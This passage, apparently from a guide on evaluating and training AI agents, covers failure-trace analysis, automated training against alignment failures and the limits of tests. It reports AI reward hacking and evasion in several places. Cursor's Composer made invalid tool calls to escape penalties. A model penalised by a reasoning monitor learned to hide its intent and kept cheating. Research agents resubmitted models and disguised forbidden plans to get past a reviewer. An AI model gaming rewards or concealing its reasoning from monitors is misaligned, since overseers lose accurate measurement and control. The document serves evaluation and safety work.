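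The researchers tested 119 of 239 explanations. The error recurred in no sibling for 48 of them, met the two-thirds standard for only 20, and recurred more weakly for 26. The other 25 had too few siblings to tell. Many plausible explanations of a single trace may therefore not hold for others.

But if an error is rare, its failure to recur is weak evidence against an explanation. With three siblings and three runs of each, an error that occurs in 10% of runs has a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of never appearing. Recurrence doesn't prove the explanation either, because every sibling keeps the suspected condition. To show that the condition matters, the researchers would also need to run tasks without it and find that the error is rarer.

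Two people checked the descriptions for 30 failures. They accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions on average and rejected 83% of similar but wrong ones. This is good evidence that the descriptions fit the failures as the system explained them, though the sample is small. A larger automatic check found 88.5% agreement, but it used the same model that had assigned the descriptions.

### Training on known failures

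A test can also provide a training signal. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). The failures came from public benchmarks, not from traces of real use.

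For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

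The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. So an agent couldn't win by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring the rest. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

Chen and colleagues used separate evidence for training, selection and final testing. They chose among the leading methods using a held-out benchmark that the agents had no access to, then tested the chosen method with Petri, a tool that runs simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. For all ten failures, models trained with the top-scoring method did better than the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Models trained with the chosen methods also did better than untrained ones in almost every Petri comparison, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

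These results are encouraging for failures that a team can already measure. They are weaker evidence about a failure that someone has just found in a trace, because the agents need a benchmark to work on. Chen and colleagues list as future work a tool that would build an evaluation from a few examples of a new failure. They also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

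Companies can train more directly on real use. In a 2026 post about Composer, the coding model in its editor, Cursor describes using people's reactions to the model's work as a reward. Composer learned to exploit gaps in this reward. For example, Cursor at first discarded runs with invalid tool calls, and the model learned to make such calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those runs as failures.

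In late 2025, OpenAI described how it had used past ChatGPT conversations to evaluate a new model. It removed identifying details and had the model write a new final reply to each conversation. Real requests are less likely than invented ones to look like a test to the model. This method is harder to use with agents, because someone also has to restore the files, accounts and websites that the original agent was working with.

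### Outdated tests, overfitting and evasion

Tests lose value as models improve. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's single-attempt tests missed the model's gains on longer tasks. *AI Evals* suggests making a test harder once every version passes it, or running it less often. But Anthropic expects regression tests to pass nearly all the time, since they are meant to detect when something breaks. The right choice depends mostly on cost. The shop's schema check costs little beyond the agent's run, so the developer can keep it for years, while an expensive judge of writing style that never finds a fault is hard to justify. Husain and Shankar would still run an expensive test before each release if the failure could do serious harm, such as disclosing a legal client's secrets.

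A suite built from past failures can also lead a team to fix the examples without fixing the behaviour. The shop's developer might write "never change the price column", which would pass her test but leave every other column at risk. She can check for this with a similar task that she doesn't use while revising the instructions, such as one about product weights stored in whole grams. Chen and colleagues found that methods agents developed against a single benchmark didn't generalise.

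Held-out tests can still miss failures that the team hasn't thought to look for, so the team also needs to review new traces. Husain and Shankar recommend reviewing at least 100 every two to four weeks, with 10 to 20 a week in between. If the agent passes more tests but breaks instructions just as often in randomly sampled traces, the team has probably improved only its test results.

Training a model against a detector can also teach it to avoid detection, which lowers its measured failure rate even if it still fails. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied a model that cheated on coding tasks and often stated its plan in its reasoning. When they penalised reasoning that a monitor had flagged, the model eventually learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating, so the monitor's alarms alone would have made the training look successful.

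Even without such training, an agent may try to get around a check. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of their agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score through random variation. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. The true number may be higher, because models did the detecting.

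The best protection is to check the result with evidence that wasn't used in the training. If the shop's vendor trained its agent on a judge's labels for misleading reports, it could compare a sample of reports with the state of the database. A held-out test stops being independent once a team uses it to choose between versions. In a further experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its Petri score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise that score, so the 65% isn't an independent test of the result.
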